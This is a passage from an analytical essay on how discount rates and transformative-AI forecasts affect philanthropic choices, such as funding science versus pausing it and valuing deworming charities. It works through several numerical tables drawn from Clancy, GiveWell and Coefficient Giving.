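Some critics of constant discount rates similarly suggest that forecasts become less reliable as the world changes, rather than simply as time passes. If growth became ten times as fast, we might be able to forecast only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. The discount rate would then rise as AGI approached and fall again once technology had little room left to improve.

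We can calculate this by cutting the weight by a fixed share each time the world economy doubles. At 3% growth, a doubling takes about 23 years, so Clancy's 2% a year is equivalent to losing 38% of the weight per doubling. If growth jumped to 30%, the economy would double every 2.6 years and the rate would be about 16% a year. Ten years at that rate would remove 83% of the weight, as much as 89 years at 3% growth. If growth stopped for good after output had risen a thousandfold, the weight would stay at about 0.9% of its starting value.

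This fits the hunter's experience better than a constant rate does, since the world changed less between 8000 BC and 7000 BC than it has since 1900. It also doesn't assume that the years after 2100 must resemble the years before. But output is an imperfect measure of change. A nuclear war could end the present regime in a year of no growth, so the planner would still need a separate hazard for disasters. Nobody seems to have tested the central claim, though one could check whether twenty-year forecasts have gone wrong more often for fast-growing countries such as China than for slow-growing ones.

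## How much does the choice of rate change a decision?

A planner need not settle the discount rate if every plausible rate leads to the same choice. Clancy's study of science offers one test of whether the rate changes the choice, because it compares harms that begin in about 15 years with benefits that begin in about 74. Charities that treat children now so that they earn more as adults offer another test, over a shorter period.

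### A normal year of science or a pause

Clancy estimates that new science takes about 20 years to become technology in rich countries, and another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. The 54-year figure is the midpoint between a 60-year lag for income and a 48-year lag for health. For example, world life expectancy in 2019 was 72.8 years, which the United States had reached in 1976.

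An engineered virus would spread around the world in weeks, so the harm would come sooner. Clancy reads the tournament's forecasts as implying that small groups will be able to make much deadlier viruses from about 2038, 15 years after his starting date. Pausing science for a year would delay this until 2039.

The table shows the return on a dollar spent on science, again as a multiple of the benefit of giving that dollar to someone earning $50,000. All the figures use the 2% rate and leave out extinction.

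| Danger from engineered viruses | Added yearly chance of death | Return, simple model | Return, realistic health model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters' | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Experts' | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

The return falls to zero, making a pause just as good, when the added yearly chance of death reaches about 0.15% in the simple model or 0.13% in the realistic one. Covid-19 killed roughly 10 million people in 2021, or 0.13% of humanity. The viruses would have to kill about that share of people every year to cancel the benefits of science, and the experts forecast less than a third of that.

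The simple model gives much higher returns because a pause permanently lowers population growth in it, from 0.6% a year to 0.5967%, and the gap in population widens forever. In the realistic model the number of births is fixed, and a pause sets medicine back by about seven months. (The simple model also contains what looks like a slip. Clancy credits science with 56% of the yearly fall in death rates, but the formula takes away only the other 44% during a pause. Correcting this would raise the 331 to about 400.)

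Exactly when the danger begins matters little. In the simple model, the return under the experts' forecast is 239 if the danger begins in 15 years, and would be 227 if it began next year. If the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that a pause can't delay them, the return is 305.

### Why a higher rate favours the pause

A pause saves people from an extra year of danger in the late 2030s and doesn't make anyone poorer or sicker until around 2097. A unit of wellbeing in year 15 counts 1.3 times as much as one in year 74 at the tournament experts' discount rate of 0.46% a year, 3.3 times as much at 2%, and six times as much at 3%.

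The next table shows how the discount rate affects the simple model's result. Only the 2% row is Clancy's. The other rows come from putting different rates into his formula and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Yearly rate | Return with no added danger | Break-even added chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14 | 0.03% |
| 3% | 54 | 0.06% |
| 2% | 331 | 0.15% |
| 1% | about 13,000 | 0.42% |
| 0.7% | about 660,000 | 0.56% |
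| 0.46% | infinite | 0.70% |

The experts' 0.0385% is above the break-even only at 4%, and the switch comes at about 3.6%. That is higher than even the 3.3% we get by using the top of the Open Philanthropy panel's range for AI. So as long as extinction is left out, the choice between science and a pause comes out the same at every rate Clancy considered. (With extinction included, as we saw, a low rate can favour the pause.)

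### Where the simple model breaks

The infinite return at 0.46% is a fault in the model. Clancy assumes that the population grows by 0.6% a year for as long as the present regime lasts. Each year's contribution to the total is therefore the previous year's multiplied by

p × 1.006 × (1 − d)

and by a little more for rising incomes. Here p is the yearly chance of staying in the regime and d is the added yearly chance of death. The total is finite only if this product is below 1.

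At 2%, the product is about 0.986, so the contributions shrink. At 0.46%, p is 0.9954, and even with the experts' added danger the product is 0.9954 × 1.006 × 0.999615, or about 1.001, so the contributions grow forever. The regime has only a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but if it does, there will be nearly 400 times as many people, about 3.2 trillion.

The same thing happens at 0.05% and 0.15%, so the simple model has no finite answer at three of the four tournament rates. It works at 0.7%, but only just, which is why the return there is so enormous. (A break-even still exists at 0.46% because an added death rate of 0.7% a year would more than cancel the population growth.)

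The problem doesn't arise if the population is stable. In the realistic model, the population levels off at about 13 billion, so the product eventually becomes p, which is always below 1. Incomes still rise, but in Clancy's logarithmic formula 1% growth adds only 0.01 units of wellbeing each year, and p^t shrinks faster than wellbeing grows. The rate still greatly affects the size of the answer. Suppose the population is stable and a small income gain starts in year 75 and lasts as long as the regime does. Compared with its value at 2%, the gain is worth about 14 times as much at 0.46% and 175 times as much at 0.05%.

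The discount rate matters to a funder who has other uses for the money. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the funder's threshold for health and development grants in the same units as Clancy's returns. A dollar has to do about 1,000 times as much good as it would for someone earning $50,000. At 2%, the average dollar of science is far below that in both models. The income part of the realistic return is 39 at 2%, but it would pass 1,000 by itself at rates below roughly 0.3%. So a funder choosing between science and malaria nets has to consider the rate, even though it can mostly be ignored when deciding whether science should pause.

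### Charities that pay off in adulthood

GiveWell applies its disputed 4% rate to fewer benefits than critics sometimes suggest. According to an internal note (GiveWell, 2020), it uses the rate mainly for the extra income that healthier children earn later in life, and doesn't discount the deaths that its top charities prevent. The rate therefore matters most for deworming (giving children pills against parasitic worms), where nearly all of the value GiveWell sees comes from the children's higher earnings as adults.

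*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* bases its case for a higher discount rate on two forecasts made in 2022. Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040, which converts to 3.8% a year. A survey of 738 experts had a median date of 2059, which converts to 1.9% a year. Both are above the 1.4% that GiveWell allows for all kinds of upheaval combined. After adding something for other upheavals, such as wars and pandemics, the post tries total discount rates of 7% and 5%. The 7% rate cuts the estimated value of deworming by about 45%, and the 5% rate cuts it by 19%.

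The post calls its conversion naive, because AI was less likely to arrive in 2023 than in the late 2030s. It suggests dropping the constant rate and estimating, for each year, the chance that no major change has happened yet.

Suppose a pill given to a seven-year-old this year raises that child's wellbeing by 1 unit a year for 40 years, starting in 11 years. Without discounting, the gain is 40 units. The table shows the gain's value for three yearly chances of an upheaval, assuming for now that an upheaval would end the gain. GiveWell used about 0.5% in 2018 and now uses 1.4%, while 3% is close to the top of the Open Philanthropy panel's range for AGI. The last column adds the other 2.6 percentage points in GiveWell's rate, which account for rising incomes and for benefits that its analysis leaves out.

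| Yearly chance of upheaval | Value of the gain | Value with GiveWell's other 2.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34.4 | 16.3 |
| 1.4% | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| 3% | 16.8 | 8.5 |

Moving from 1.4% to 3% cuts the value by about a third. That is enough to change a ranking of similar charities, but it is tiny compared with the differences in the science example, because the gain here ends within 50 years.

Uncertainty about the rate also matters less over 50 years. If 0.5% and 3% are equally likely, the average of the values at those two rates is 25.6, only 7% more than the 23.8 we get from the average rate of 1.75%. For the waste store's endless leak, averaging raised the total seventeenfold. A companion post, *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, tries several spreads of possible rates and finds that averaging could raise the value of deworming by 10% or more.

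### Would AI end the gain?

A commenter on the timelines post objected that transformative AI might take years to have much effect on the poorest countries. The author had been picturing either a collapse or growth of at least 20% a year, and agreed that a slower change would weaken the argument, but doubted that the delay would be long enough to matter much.

In the example, the delay between AI's arrival and its effect on the place where the child lives matters a lot. If the whole 3% is for AI and the delay is 20 years, the gain is worth 29.4 units instead of 16.8, the same as with a rate of about 1% and no delay. With a ten-year delay, it is worth 22.8. Clancy cites a study by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri in which technologies took an average of 44 years to be adopted across countries, and with a delay that long the gain would lose almost none of its value. AI might spread much faster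 than tractors or telephones did, especially if it can install itself, but GiveWell would need to assume that it spreads almost at once to justify adding the full 3%.

Getting richer would not eliminate the gain entirely, either. GiveWell's formula for wellbeing uses an η of 1.59, so a given percentage rise in income is worth less to a richer person. If a boom made the grown-up child 13.8 times as rich, the same percentage gain would be worth 13.8^(1 − 1.59), or 21%, of its original value. Counting that remaining value raises the 16.8 units to 21.7, even if the boom arrives everywhere immediately.

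AI could also end the earnings gain without making the child rich. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on global health and AI describes a future in which machines take over call centres and software outsourcing, investment in poor countries falls, and those countries lose a common route out of poverty. A healthy worker might then earn no more than a sick one. In that case the earnings gain should get the full discount for AI, but saving a life or giving cash would be worth at least as much as before.

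The same commenter thought that saving a life today could become more valuable if AI made lives much longer or better. Without transformative AI, a child saved from malaria might expect to live another 65 years. A one-in-five chance of 50 extra years would add ten years to that, while the tournament experts' estimate of a 0.08% chance of extinction each year would subtract less than two. These odds are only illustrative, but they show why a high chance of transformative AI is a poor reason to discount lives saved now. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a decade or two would reach a different conclusion.

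### What GiveWell has done

GiveWell does not appear to have raised its allowance for upheaval because of AI. Rethink Priorities, in the review GiveWell commissioned, tentatively recommended keeping the allowance at 1.4%. When a reader asked about discounting later benefits steeply, GiveWell replied that even a total rate of 10% probably wouldn't change its list of top charities, although it would make deworming look worse.

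Joshi (2022), in *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates*, tested this by changing the rate in a copy of GiveWell's model.

| Programme | Change in value at 5% | Change in value at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Deworming (four charities) | −17% to −19% | −64% to −68% |
| Malaria nets | −5% | −14% |
| Malaria medicine | −3% | −9% |
| Cash transfers | −2% | −11% |

Only 0.1 percentage points of Joshi's own 2.3% allowance for upheaval are for AI, compared with 1 point for pandemics. The AI portion covers extinction but not an economic boom. Two people could therefore agree that 1.4% is too low but disagree about whether AI is part of the reason.

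Whether the lower values change a decision depends on how close a charity is to the funding threshold. At a 4% rate, Joshi values the SCI Foundation, a deworming charity, at 13.5 times as much as giving cash. This multiple falls to 11 at 5% and 4.3 at 10%, and would be about 7.4 at the 7% suggested in the timelines post. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell lowered its threshold this year from 8 times its benchmark to 6. If the 2022 estimates still held, a 7% rate would have ruled out the charity under the old threshold but not the new one.

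That announcement attributes GiveWell's faster grantmaking to its larger research team, bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and expected donations, and doesn't mention AI. Coefficient Giving, which is providing the $1 billion, cites AI as a secondary reason to spend sooner. If AI goes well, the world could become so rich that it needs much less aid, and money saved for later would do less good.

The rate also affects when to give. If the yearly chance that the need disappears is 0.5%, postponing a grant for ten years reduces its expected value by 5%. At 1.4% the reduction is 13%, and at 3% it is 26%. A donor has to compare those losses with what the money could earn in the meantime and with how fast good opportunities are running out. Coefficient Giving puts more weight on how fast opportunities are running out, because it expects many more donors soon. It is also offering $10 million to $30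 million for work on global health and AI, including research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change. It says most of its health and growth programmes still don't focus on the possibility that AI will transform the economy.

### Early effects and late ones

How much the rate matters depends on how long an effect takes to begin and how long it lasts. The table compares the treated child with two other projects. A clinic does 1 unit of good a year for the next 20 years and then closes. A scientific discovery does nothing for 74 years and then does 1 unit of good a year forever. As before, an upheaval ends all of these benefits.

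| Project | Total at 0.05% | Total at 0.7% | Total at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 19.9 | 18.6 | 16.3 |
| Treated child | 39.4 | 32.4 | 22.2 |
| Discovery | 1,926 | 84 | 11 |

Raising the rate from the lowest tournament rate to Clancy's 2% reduces the clinic's value by less than a fifth. That is smaller than the usual uncertainty about how many patients a clinic will cure, so a planner whose projects pay off within about 20 years has little reason to study AI forecasts before choosing a rate. Treating the child is a better choice than the clinic at every rate up to about 3.7%.

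The choice between the clinic and the discovery, by contrast, reverses within the disputed range. At 0.7% the discovery is worth more than four times as much as the clinic, and at 2% it is worth a third less. They are equal at about 1.7%. A planner who works out that figure first only has to judge whether the yearly chance of an upheaval that would end the benefits is above or below it, rather than settle on an exact discount rate.
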